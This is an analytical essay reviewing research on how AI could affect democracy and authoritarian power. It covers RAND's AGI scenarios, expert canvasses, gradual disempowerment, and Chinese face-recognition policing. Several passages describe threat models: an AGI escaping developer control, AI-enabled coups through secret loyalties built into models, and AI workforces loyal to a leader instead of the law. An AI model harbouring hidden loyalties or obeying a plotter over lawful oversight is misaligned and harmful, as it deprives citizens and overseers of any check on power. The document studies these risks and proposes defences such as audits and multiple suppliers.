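RAND published a set of scenarios in July 2025 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, define this as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. They cross the number of developers with four possible results for the balance of power between countries:

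| | AGI strengthens the US | AGI strengthens US adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One leading developer | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Scenario axes are usually causes, such as the speed of progress, but the columns here are outcomes, so the researchers had to work out what would need to be true for each one to occur. They interviewed 26 people, including AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, and chose futures for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood. They acknowledge that most interviewees were AI experts, whose blind spots may have carried over into the scenarios.

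Pavel and colleagues regard centralisation as perhaps the most crucial factor. If AGI takes enormous computing power, or governments restrict the sale of chips, few organisations will be able to build it. If it is cheap to build, or someone steals a finished model, many will have it. Many of their interviewees thought that a few systems would be easier to govern than a large number, but some also worried that a handful of powerful states or companies could threaten democracy. In The Wild Frontier, so many corporations, criminals and political radicals have AGI that governments exhaust themselves responding. This weakens authoritarian governments, as well as any government that people might ask to protect them from a company.

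The two futures in which one country wins depend heavily on assumptions about institutions. In The New '90s, AI is better at attack than defence, so the US government takes direct control of AI development. The researchers assume that AGI supports, or at least does not undermine, the state's legitimacy, and that officials and companies find good ways to govern it. They name no court, legislature or other body that could stop this government from using AGI against its own citizens.

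In Authoritarian Advantage, China leads in using AGI across society. It gains influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power. Authoritarian governments use automated surveillance to identify dissidents with almost perfect accuracy, and they steer groups by mapping who knows whom. The United States is too busy with disinformation, unemployment and unrest at home to do much about it.

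Pavel and colleagues offer several reasons why AGI might favour autocracies, including that it might make central planning more effective. During the Cold War, many Western intellectuals wrongly feared that Soviet planners would outperform markets. But AGI could process far more information than any planning ministry, so the old argument against central planning may need re-examining, though this does not show that planners would now outperform markets.

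Another reason is the "dictator's dilemma", in which frightened subordinates tell a ruler what he wants to hear, so he governs on bad information. The researchers suggest that AGI could solve this because it would be inherently loyal and presumably truthful. Both claims are doubtful. A system that learns about the country from officials' reports will take in their flattering figures, and a ruler who punishes bad news may well have his AI trained to avoid it too. The AGI Coup assumes the opposite of loyalty, that developers fail to control AGI and it pursues goals of its own. It is uncertain whether AGI can be made to obey its owner, and an autocrat has no obvious advantage in solving that technical problem.

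Their remaining reason, which is probably true, is that privacy laws, civil liberties and public consultation slow democracies down. But in a contest over who deploys AI fastest, every protection counts as a handicap, including the friction among officials that *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* describes as supporting the liberal state. If a country lost a year because its courts struck down a surveillance system, it would look worse in RAND's table, though it might be a freer place to live.

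Democracies gain the advantage in the Multilateral Coalition future. The United States and its allies deny advanced chips to their rivals, and widely available AI helps ordinary organisations defend themselves against cyberattacks and other abuses. But "democracies" here means a group of allied countries, and the table has no category for a democracy that becomes authoritarian from within. A US government that ignored its courts could still appear in the column where AGI strengthens the United States.

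*How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), an earlier RAND paper, sorts four scenarios by who controls AI: American companies, the US government, Chinese organisations or an international consortium. This set leaves more room than RAND's later one for behavioural control inside a democracy with no foreign adversary involved. In the first scenario, companies gather consumers' data aggressively and the government barely intervenes. The experts consulted in 2023 thought China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance but might integrate existing AI more successfully, which is also the kind of lead it has in Authoritarian Advantage.

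### Can people say no, and can AI?

In November 2023, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts how AI would have changed life by 2040. In one of the more than 150 replies, an essayist reduces the future to two uncertainties. The first is whether people can see the role AI plays in their lives and, ideally, make choices about it. The second is whether AI can recognise that an instruction would lead to violations of law or human rights, and refuse to carry it out. The essayist takes the second idea from American military training, which teaches service members to refuse illegal orders, and argues that software could do this without being anything like a person, because it would only have to predict the likely results of its instructions.

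Two yes/no questions give four worlds:

- In Careful Choices, people can refuse AI and AI can refuse people. The essayist considers this the healthiest outcome and expects it to have the most transparent institutions.
- In AI as Infrastructure, people can refuse but AI obeys. It resembles corporations today, which are influential but largely subject to human decisions, bad ones included.
- In Angel on the King's Shoulder, AI can refuse but people can't. Those in charge use it as an ethical adviser or monitor, in what the essayist calls a benevolent dictatorship.
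- In And Then It Got Worse, neither can refuse. The essayist finds this "depressingly close" to the 2020s.

Careful Choices preserves autonomy. AI as Infrastructure can preserve it too, because people who understand what a system does and can refuse it are still acting on their own reasons. However, they have no protection if the person giving the orders ignores their choice. Angel on the King's Shoulder may be a safe place to live, but the residents' safety depends on an AI declining to persecute them, and they can't inspect or overrule its judgement.

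The first question covers both whether people see the control and whether they have a choice about it. People can see it without having a choice, as in the invented city whose residents knew about the cameras but had nobody to appeal to. Splitting the question would add two scenarios in which people see the control but can't refuse it, one where the AI objects and one where it doesn't.

The second question depends on what the AI treats as grounds for refusal. If a parliament outlaws a protest, police may lawfully use cameras to identify the marchers. An AI trained to refuse only illegal orders will help them, but one that also applied human rights standards might refuse. If a government chooses the standard, it can also change it. The essayist doubts that developers would build in refusal without legal pressure, and thinks that pressure would probably come only after some awful event that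 a refusal could have prevented. This safeguard therefore relies on lawmakers who are willing to limit their own government's tools. The safeguard would matter most if AI had replaced the soldiers and officials who might have refused.

The essay is a few paragraphs long and gives no evidence that any of its worlds is likely. It is useful because it builds refusal into the axes that define its scenarios, whereas the Centre for Future Generations and RAND leave refusal to the narrative. It also attributes the worst outcomes to the institutions and leaders who decide how to use AI, and predicts that these outcomes will follow if profit comes first.

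### What 386 invited experts expect

*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, April 2026) reports a later survey by the same Center, which asked experts how well people will cope with AI. Between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026, the Center invited more than 4,000 people from technology, business, government, universities and non-profit groups. Of these, 386 answered at least one question and 251 answered an open-ended one in writing.

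Most of them (82%) expect AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years, and another 13% expect this in 20 to 30 years. 56% said that AI that advanced would influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. While 45% thought people would be only a little resilient or not at all, about half thought they would be somewhat to very resilient. They were evenly split on whether people would be satisfied, with 33% expecting more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 31% the reverse, and 33% equal amounts.

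Loss of human agency worried the respondents most. Many wrote that most people, or at least many, will passively accept AI's influence and feel no need to be resilient. One predicted "analog communities" of people living in "dumb homes", much like the refusers in Diplomacy. But the respondents generally trusted institutions more than individual resilience, and some proposed measures such as a legal right to contest automated decisions and independent safety audits before release.

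A population can be resilient without resisting anything, because someone who adjusts cheerfully to constant scoring has also coped well. The 45% therefore doesn't measure the share of experts who expect people to give in.

Anderson and Rainie call the exercise a non-scientific canvassing, based on a nonrandom sample. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. If all 386 respondents answered the question about AI's role, about 317 of them (82%) agreed. The share of the 4,000 invitees who agree could then be as low as 8%, if all the nonrespondents disagree, or as high as 98%, if they all agree. Neither extreme is plausible, but the canvass data cannot narrow the range. The invitees were not a random sample of experts either, so even a full response would not have shown what experts in general think.

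Even with a perfect sample, the canvass would have measured opinion rather than produced forecasts. A forecast names an event, a date and a probability so that people can later check it and compare forecasters' records. Nobody could determine in 2036 whether AI "influences, guides or controls" most decisions, because the phrase covers both a film recommendation and a refused loan. The questions about coping have no common date because each respondent answered for the year they expected AI to be far more advanced. The canvass is better evidence of what worries people who follow AI closely, and its written answers are more useful for this than its percentages.

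### The assumptions side by side

Of the three scenario exercises, only RAND's deals directly with authoritarian government, so the last column for the other two is partly inference.

| Exercise | Axes | Assumption about institutions | Path to preserved autonomy | Path to authoritarian spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Speed of progress; concentration of development | Regulators are willing to confront companies, but may lack an alternative supplier | People can switch to open or European models, as in The Agent Economy | Regulators depend on the companies they are meant to check; security agencies keep AI that the public can't use |
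| Pavel and colleagues, 2025 | Number of developers; which countries gain power | Democratic institutions survive when the US wins; legal protections slow adoption | Allied democracies lead, and widely available AI helps society defend itself | China leads in using AGI and exports surveillance; autocrats get loyal, truthful AI |
| Essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center | Whether people can see and refuse AI; whether AI can refuse people | Developers build in refusal only under legal pressure, probably after a disaster | People can refuse, ideally with AI that refuses unlawful orders too | People can't see or refuse the systems, and AI carries out every order |

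## Scenarios in which people's refusal stops mattering

A refusal has force when somebody in power needs the person who refuses. A government facing a general strike has to negotiate because it can't run the trains by itself, and a president who wants a crowd dispersed needs police who will do it. Governments also need people's taxes and, in democracies, their votes. In several recent scenarios, AI removes these needs, so people can still object but nobody in power loses much by ignoring them.

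Rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing the population, are a partial test of this premise. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses them to show that a state becomes more independent of its citizens when it needs their money less. The test is partial because an oil state still needs soldiers and clerks. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenue, but it was one before it found the oil. Established institutions may therefore survive a change that would have stopped them from forming.

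### Gradual disempowerment

AI researchers usually call software "aligned" when it does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole societies. People keep an economy or a state aligned explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because neither can run without their work and judgement. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit kind matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

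These scenarios start with the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Shops sell coffee because customers have money to buy it, and most customers have money because they work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. AI may compete in nearly all cognitive work, which would leave workers with few other jobs to move to. Firms that insist on human oversight would lose business to firms that don't. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would speed up the change. As people lost wages, companies would have less reason to make what they want, and a strike would achieve little against an employer that could use AI instead.

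Culture has a different safeguard, which is that ideas have always needed people to carry them. An ideology that destroyed its believers therefore eventually died out. Kulveit and colleagues expect this safeguard to weaken once AI systems write, select and pass on many of the ideas in circulation. Their example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually train such behaviour out of their products. The example therefore shows that machines can spread a cultural pattern, but it is not evidence that people are unable to stop one.

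In this account, the state loses three reasons to care about its citizens, even though elections could continue throughout. If it can tax AI profits, it has less need of a skilled and productive population. If machines do the work of police and soldiers, it no longer depends on people who might refuse to act against their neighbours. And if software drafts and interprets the law, people may be unable to use the law without more software.

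Nobody has to intend any of this, and the obvious remedy for one part of the problem can make another part worse. If wages collapse, a government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but this makes people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. If AI-made media are doing harm, the state can regulate them, but this gives officials more control over what people hear. Giving voters more power over officials leaves the state more exposed to whatever is shaping voters' opinions. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of the profit on lobbying for looser rules.

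Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little influence over where society goes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment requires much more, because AI systems would have to outbid people for land and energy while governments let it happen. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment. They favour rules that limit AI's autonomy but expect them mostly to delay it, since such rules are costly to follow and countries that reject them may grow faster.

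### Coups that don't need many people

Gradual disempowerment has no villain. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe a faster route that does. The starting point of *AI-enabled coups* is that even dictators rely on other people today, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. AI that surpassed the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could change that. Forethought, the research organisation behind the report, considers the likeliest plotters to be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and thinks they could succeed even in an established democracy. It names three sources of risk:

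- An AI workforce could be loyal to one leader, with no loyalty to the law or the institution.
- Somebody could build in a secret loyalty that inspectors would find hard to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

Replacing many people with copies of one AI model can make refusal less likely to stop a coup, even if the model is as likely to refuse as each person was. Suppose, as an invented example, that a coup needs ten army units to obey, a single refusal would stop it, and each unit has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Now suppose copies of one AI model run all ten units, and the model also has a 20% chance of refusing. The copies behave alike, so the chance that all ten obey is 80%. If the units ran on models from four independent suppliers, each with a 20% chance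 of refusing, it would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

The example exaggerates the difference, because soldiers watch one another and often obey or refuse together. It still supports the report's recommendation that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Davidson and colleagues also want companies to audit models for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with multiple stakeholders. Training models to refuse unlawful orders, as the essayist in Elon University's collection proposed, would help too, but a plotter would have to corrupt only one model if every unit ran the same one.

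### Government as a loop

In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues look for the places where people lose influence. They describe government as a loop with three stages. At the input stage, people vote, petition, protest, sue and answer consultations. At the processing stage, legislatures, courts and agencies weigh this input and decide. At the feedback stage, these bodies publish their decisions and reasons, which people need to challenge a decision or ask for something else. The loop breaks if decisions stop depending on people's input, or if people can't understand the decisions well enough to contest them.

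The draft names seven ways in which AI could break it. Some would remain even if every model behaved exactly as its developer wanted.

| Failure | What happens | Would better-behaved models help? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | People write and think with a few similar models, so public debate contains fewer ways of seeing a problem | Partly, but today's training methods contribute to it |
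| Belief reinforcement | Assistants tuned to please users harden the views they already hold | Partly, if companies reward honesty over satisfaction |
| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written submissions exceed what officials can read | No |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content is much cheaper to produce than to check | Only against the most blatant fakes |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reliably reconstruct how an AI system reached a decision | Partly, but secrecy and sheer volume remain |
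| Normative centralisation | Governments buy models with the developer's values built in | Only if the public has a say in those values |
| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less and AI suppliers more | No |

The loop is easiest to follow in the case of congested bureaucracy. Suppose a city asks residents whether the police should have face recognition cameras. Ten officials can each read 20 submissions a day, so 5,000 submissions take them 25 working days. Writing one used to take an evening, which kept the numbers down. Now an AI assistant drafts one in a minute, and another 40,000 residents send one each. They are real people who mean what they say, and no two submissions are the same. Reading all 45,000 would take the officials 225 working days.

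The officials can also no longer treat a detailed, well-argued letter as a rough sign that the writer knew something or cared a lot. Now that AI can draft such letters, one from a resident who spent a weekend studying the plans may look just like one from a resident who pressed a button.

None of the city's options is good. It can have software sort the letters, but then the software's errors affect who gets heard. It can try to reject AI-written text, but light editing often defeats detectors, and real residents are behind these letters. It can require complicated forms or charge for faster handling, which mostly keeps out people with little time or money. When the city publishes its decision, no resident can tell whether her letter made any difference. If she gives up on consultations, the result is much the same as if the city had stopped holding them.

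The residents in this example were trying to resist, and the assistants that helped them object also made each objection count for less.

Officials can be overwhelmed because they have limited time to read. After the 2020 American election, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert substantial staff time from running elections to finding documents. The case shows how easily requests can overwhelm an office, but the activists didn't need AI, so it isn't evidence that AI has made consultations useless.

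Consulting randomly selected citizens could avoid the problem, because nobody gains influence by sending more letters. In 2024, after deepfake advertisements impersonating public figures spread on social media, Taiwan randomly selected 447 citizens and put them in 44 online discussion rooms. An AI system combined their proposals the same day. A law followed with support from several parties, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. However, a before-and-after figure can't show how much of the fall was due to the law, and one contributor to their draft, Audrey Tang, was Taiwan's digital minister when the assembly met. The subject was also easier than police cameras would be, because few people defend such advertisements, whereas an assembly on police cameras would be asking the government to limit itself.

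### Signing what the software prepared

Suppose a city stops reading the letters it receives and has an AI system turn them into a two-page recommendation, which an official signs. The official still has the authority to decide, but the system has determined what she knows about the case. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that power can drift this way without any change in the law.

Niu takes the idea from imperial China. After a rebellion, the Tang court used eunuchs to carry urgent documents past the slow civil service. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and if news of a famine reached him too late, he made his decision without it. In 1380, the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister so that he could hold all executive power himself. He couldn't handle all the paperwork, so secretaries came to attach a proposed reply to each document.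 An emperor could reject any proposal, but then he had to work out an answer himself, whereas approving one took a stroke of the brush. Software can fill either role, by picking ten documents out of thousands or by drafting the decision.

People sign things they haven't checked. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American court case, a lawyer submitted a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Niu cites later research in which leading AI legal research tools still made things up roughly 17% to 33% of the time. In court, the other side has every reason to look up the cases, but a welfare claimant usually can't see the file or what the software left out of it.

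Niu's two main government cases are older. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically issued debt notices to welfare recipients and left them to prove the notices wrong. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority's software treated dual nationality as one sign of possible fraud. Officials could in theory review each file, but families flagged as high risk could hardly clear themselves. Both schemes did harm for a long time before the public took much notice, but official inquiries eventually examined both, so complaints did have an effect. The cases are good evidence that automation can delay a correction, but weaker evidence that it can prevent one.

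Niu also compares ten industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. As a country's online public services improved, it became less likely to have any AI failure recorded in the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported cases. Efficient digital offices may deal with failures before the public hears about them, or they may have fewer failures. Niu concedes that the data can't show which. The main estimate, from 80 observations, also misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the version that meets it draws on only six countries. The test can show at most that the argument is plausible, and Niu calls it a plausibility probe.

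Niu's proposed remedy is to deliberately slow the approval of serious decisions. Officials would see which documents the system found and which it left out, read a case against the draft, and record their reasons before signing. Danaher doubted that human reviewers could check systems they couldn't interpret. A list of omitted documents partly solves this problem, because officials can read those documents without understanding the model. But agencies adopt these systems to save time, and Niu expects the added steps to come mainly from regulation and public purchasing rules.

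### From present trends to the scenarios

The evidence is strongest that AI lets people burden institutions for little money. In January 2024, days before a primary election, a fake recording of President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire and urged them to save their votes for November. The calls cost very little to make, but tracing them took an investigation across several states. That work was needed whether or not anyone believed the recording, and the case doesn't show that many people stayed home.

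The economic link is much less advanced, and an economy that hardly needs human workers remains a conjecture. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research suggesting that since the 1980s automation has increasingly displaced workers instead of making them more productive. That could weaken workers' bargaining power, but labour's share of American GDP has barely moved in a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues' own figure.

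No state can yet do without most of its human soldiers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe autonomous military systems as still largely in development, and the kind of coup Forethought warns about would also require leaders to put AI in charge of much of the government or army. Surveillance that makes repression easier is already in use, but human officers still act on its alerts.

The spiral in which economy, culture and state weaken one another is the hardest part to test. Companies have used money to change laws and attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades, but nobody has yet observed AI setting off the whole spiral. A few bad years in one country wouldn't show that it was irreversible.

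### What might keep institutions responsive

The most natural objection is that institutions check one another, as when states regulate markets and voters replace governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these connections can do harm as easily as good, citing tobacco as one example. But many governments did eventually restrict tobacco, so the example also shows a check that worked, slowly, against a rich industry.

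People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues counter with Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution rich and powerful and still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, losing power to a new elite is much less serious than being unable to afford food. The stronger objection to relying on ownership is that shares are worth something only while courts and police protect their owners, so shareholders still need a state that answers to them.

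Pensioners are a better case for optimism. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet democratic governments court them because they vote. Governments therefore have reasons to listen to people besides needing their labour. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voting may continue while politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them. Votes also count only if officials and soldiers accept the result, so a leader with a loyal AI workforce could lose an election and stay in office. Elections can replace the leverage people lose as workers, but only if the people or machines that carry out orders obey the law over the leader.

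Others expect society to adapt without a plan, as it did to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues respond that institutions may have years to adapt this time instead of decades. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI that concentrates wealth weakens the political capacity to respond. The point about speed is fair, but Acemoglu's argument applies only if wealth becomes concentrated faster than institutions react, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

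### AI agents on the citizen's side

AI might also give people back some of the leverage it takes away. If capable AI agents become cheap and many companies sell them, everyone could have one that works only for them. It could filter their feed by their own standards, hide their digital traces from companies and governments, or warn them that a chatbot companion is steering them. It could also help them challenge decisions. For example, a woman whose benefits have stopped could ask her agent to read the rules, find the mistake and draft an appeal. The agent could then find 300 other claimants with the same problem, and together they could afford to sue. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list AI delegates that speak for people among the ideas worth pursuing.

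Cheap AI agents would help most with resistance that fails because it takes too much time. Many people put up with a system they dislike because fighting it alone is exhausting and organising others is even more so. Agents would make both easier.

The first difficulty is who supplies the agent. If most people get theirs from the companies that already run their feeds and phones, it may serve those companies first. Danaher had this worry about personal assistants, and it would be less serious if people could easily switch to a rival or run an open model themselves. Because agents make appeals easy to file, appeals could also overwhelm the offices that decide them, as the letters did in the city's consultation. Some parts of politics also lose their value when people delegate them to agents. Citizens who argue face to face sometimes change their minds, or at least learn why their opponents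 care. If their agents negotiate a compromise instead, they may get a sensible policy without hearing one another.

Having an excellent agent doesn't make a person more necessary to the government. The woman's appeal works because a court has to hear it and the benefits office has to obey the ruling. Where judges answer to the government, even a better-written appeal will probably fail.

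## Face recognition and protest in China

China is the obvious place to check whether AI makes protest rarer, because its courts do not restrain the ruling Communist Party and its police have used face recognition since the mid-2010s. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that the technology reduced unrest there. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that any system for predicting dissent makes too many mistakes to control a whole population. The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because recognising a known face is much easier than picking out future protesters from millions of strangers.

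### What police bought after unrest

Beraja and colleagues combined news reports with government purchasing records. They found 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 in GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news articles around the world. They matched these episodes to prefectures, the level of government below a province. The purchasing records cover almost 3 million contracts from 2013 to 2019, and the researchers identified 28,023 of them as contracts between face recognition companies and the police or other security bodies. In one, from August 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

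"Unrest" here includes more than protests. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, such as demonstrations and hunger strikes. The others were demands, for example for a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott. Censorship could also distort the count, but Beraja and colleagues cite research showing that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone. They also get similar results for protests, demands and threats, even though some of these are more sensitive than others.

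When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a figure varies), police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A booming city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so the researchers compared each prefecture with itself over time and adjusted for income, population and government revenue. They also found that purchases were only slightly higher before unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back.

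The other check uses the weather. Suppose the residents of two cities are equally angry on a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, but a thunderstorm keeps people at home in one city while people in the other, which is dry, march. If police in the dry city then buy more face recognition, the march probably caused the purchase, because nobody had planned the purchase around a thunderstorm. Economists call weather used in this way an instrumental variable.

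The researchers used software to select the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, whether there was unrest elsewhere that day, and combinations of these. With these predictors, the estimated effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. However, the procedure divides the data at random, and the median estimate was 0.24 when the researchers repeated it with 100 different random starting points, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

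Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying face recognition, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small, early example of the change that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, in which the state needs fewer people who could refuse an order.

### Whether the purchases reduced later unrest

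A simple comparison of prefectures with and without face recognition would be misleading. Police buy the most where unrest is common, so the technology might appear to cause it. Beraja and colleagues asked a narrower question: when conditions favour unrest, does less of it happen where police already own more face recognition? In simplified form, their equation is

unrest = a × weather + b × AI + c × (weather × AI) + adjustments for place and time.

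"Weather" is the amount of unrest the weather model predicts, and "AI" is all the face recognition local police had bought by the previous quarter. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average. If c is negative, protest-friendly weather leads to less unrest where police have more AI than where they have less.

The main estimates are a = 0.92 and c = −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, weather that is one standard deviation more favourable to protest raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock is one standard deviation above average, the same weather raises unrest by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. The estimate for b is almost zero, so in average weather the technology made hardly any difference to unrest.

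| What local bodies had bought | Rise in unrest, average stock | Rise in unrest, higher stock | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition for police | 0.92 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Face recognition and cameras for police | 0.91 | 0.34 | 62% |
| Face recognition for hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies | 0.94 | 0.89 | 5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

Beraja and colleagues describe the reduction with cameras more cautiously, as a half. Cameras without face recognition did not effectively reduce unrest.

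The bottom row shows that face recognition in hospitals and schools was not associated with less unrest. It should have been if the result arose because well-run local governments both buy new technology and have calmer residents. The researchers also found that neither past unrest nor local officials' prospects of promotion explained the pattern.

This is good evidence, but the main result is not very precise. In two of the four versions, including the simplest, it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. The versions with cameras give statistically stronger results. The weather was random, but police chose whether to buy face recognition, and those who did may also have recruited informers or put pressure on activists' families. The average prefecture had 2.4 events per quarter with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few turbulent places account for much of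 the variation.

The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments. In Xinjiang, which has some of the most intensive surveillance in China, the provincial government issued almost 40% of the police AI contracts. The results may therefore show little about how the technology works where repression is harshest. Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI contributes to the state's power to coerce, not that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

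### What the companies gained

Protest also benefited the companies that sell face recognition. Beraja and colleagues tracked firms before and after their first police contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest. Two years after the contract, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the additional products were for commercial customers, in areas such as retail.

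One likely reason is that working for the police can give a company access to huge numbers of images, and what it learns from them can also improve its products for shops. The contracts also bring in money. To test whether political connections explained the growth, the researchers compared these firms with others that won contracts from non-police bodies in equally restless places. The firms with police contracts still produced more in most versions of the test, but the difference was not clear in the version that adjusted for firm and contract size. They were also more likely to start exporting.

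Beraja and colleagues say that most of the products were small advances, which a count of products does not show. They found no sign that face recognition firms without contracts were harmed. But they studied only this industry, so they could not tell whether it drew engineers and investment away from other kinds of AI.

They use "AI-tocracy" to describe a cycle in which unrest leads police to buy AI, the AI reduces later unrest, and the contracts help companies improve the technology. A demonstration that wins no concessions may therefore still prompt police spending that helps fund the tools used against the next one.

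### From recognising faces to predicting behaviour

The purchasing data end in 2019, and police are now buying different systems. Local authorities are adding vision and language models to millions of old cameras, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation. An officer can type a description, such as a woman in a red hat, and the software finds the footage. It can also alert police when a crowd forms, without needing to recognise anyone. The political scientist Minxin Pei told the Financial Times that the older network was reactive and poor at guessing the intentions of people not already on a watch list.

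The upgrade follows a string of violent attacks in public places. The Insider's *FT*, a Russian-language summary of the same investigation, reports that in 2024 the minister of public security ordered police to move towards "predictive policing". The budgets are modest because the authorities are adding software to equipment they already have. Twelve recent tenders ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district, while the first generation of the network cost about 300 billion yuan.

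Institutions across China want to feed street cameras, noise sensors, social media posts and reports from social services into models that predict incidents, according to China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026). At a police exhibition in Beijing, companies promoted cameras that they claimed could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation" (Zhang, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, 2026). ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) describes how courts and prisons also use AI.

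Patents, tenders and sales pitches show what police want, and perhaps what they have bought, but not that the newer systems prevent unrest. They are much weaker evidence than Beraja and colleagues' data. Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, describe AI policing as a workaround for China's security bureaucracy, which is still fragmented even though Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security. They think AI may create new vulnerabilities as well as remove old ones.

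### The calibration dilemma

Prediction software typically gives each person a risk score, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be before the police act. If the threshold is lower, the police catch more real opponents but also more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

The trade-off between missing the people sought and wrongly flagging others is especially severe when the people sought are rare. Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million people in a region are organising protests. On a loose setting, a face recognition system catches 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which is 990 organisers and about 100,000 other people. On a stricter setting, it catches 70% of the organisers and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else, which is 700 organisers and about 1,000 other people.

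| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers flagged | 990 | 700 |
| Organisers missed | 10 | 300 |
| Other people flagged | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Organisers as a share of those flagged | About 1% | About 41% |

A salesman could truthfully describe the loose setting as 99% accurate, yet about 99 of every 100 people it flags are innocent.

If the police have enough officers to investigate 2,000 people, they can investigate everyone flagged on the strict setting and find all 700 organisers among them. On the loose setting, 2,000 people picked at random from the list would include only about 20 organisers. A police force with limited staff may therefore catch more opponents on the strict setting, even though it flags fewer of them.

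Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI will not remove the dilemma, and they conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". They are right about a perfect one, but a government may settle for much less. In a population of about 10 million with 1,000 organisers, a better system might catch 99% of the organisers while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of everyone else, which would give 990 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones. Choosing a threshold would still involve a trade-off, but a much milder one. Even small error rates produce many wrong flags when targets are rare, but this arithmetic does not establish how small those rates can become.

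Their other two reasons concern people's behaviour and are harder to overcome with better engineering. Once citizens learn which words or movements attract attention, they use coded language or leave their phones at home, so the behaviour the model is meant to detect changes. *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post, quotes a paper that calls a related problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in which repression makes people guard what they reveal, leaving less useful information for training the AI.

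Officials also manipulate the data. They may hide incidents when they have to demonstrate stability, or exaggerate them when they have to demonstrate vigilance. AI may therefore not solve the dictator's dilemma that Pavel and colleagues describe. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) likewise disputes the common assumption that autocracies benefit more from AI because they can use it without oversight. Oversight slows governments down but also helps them discover mistakes.

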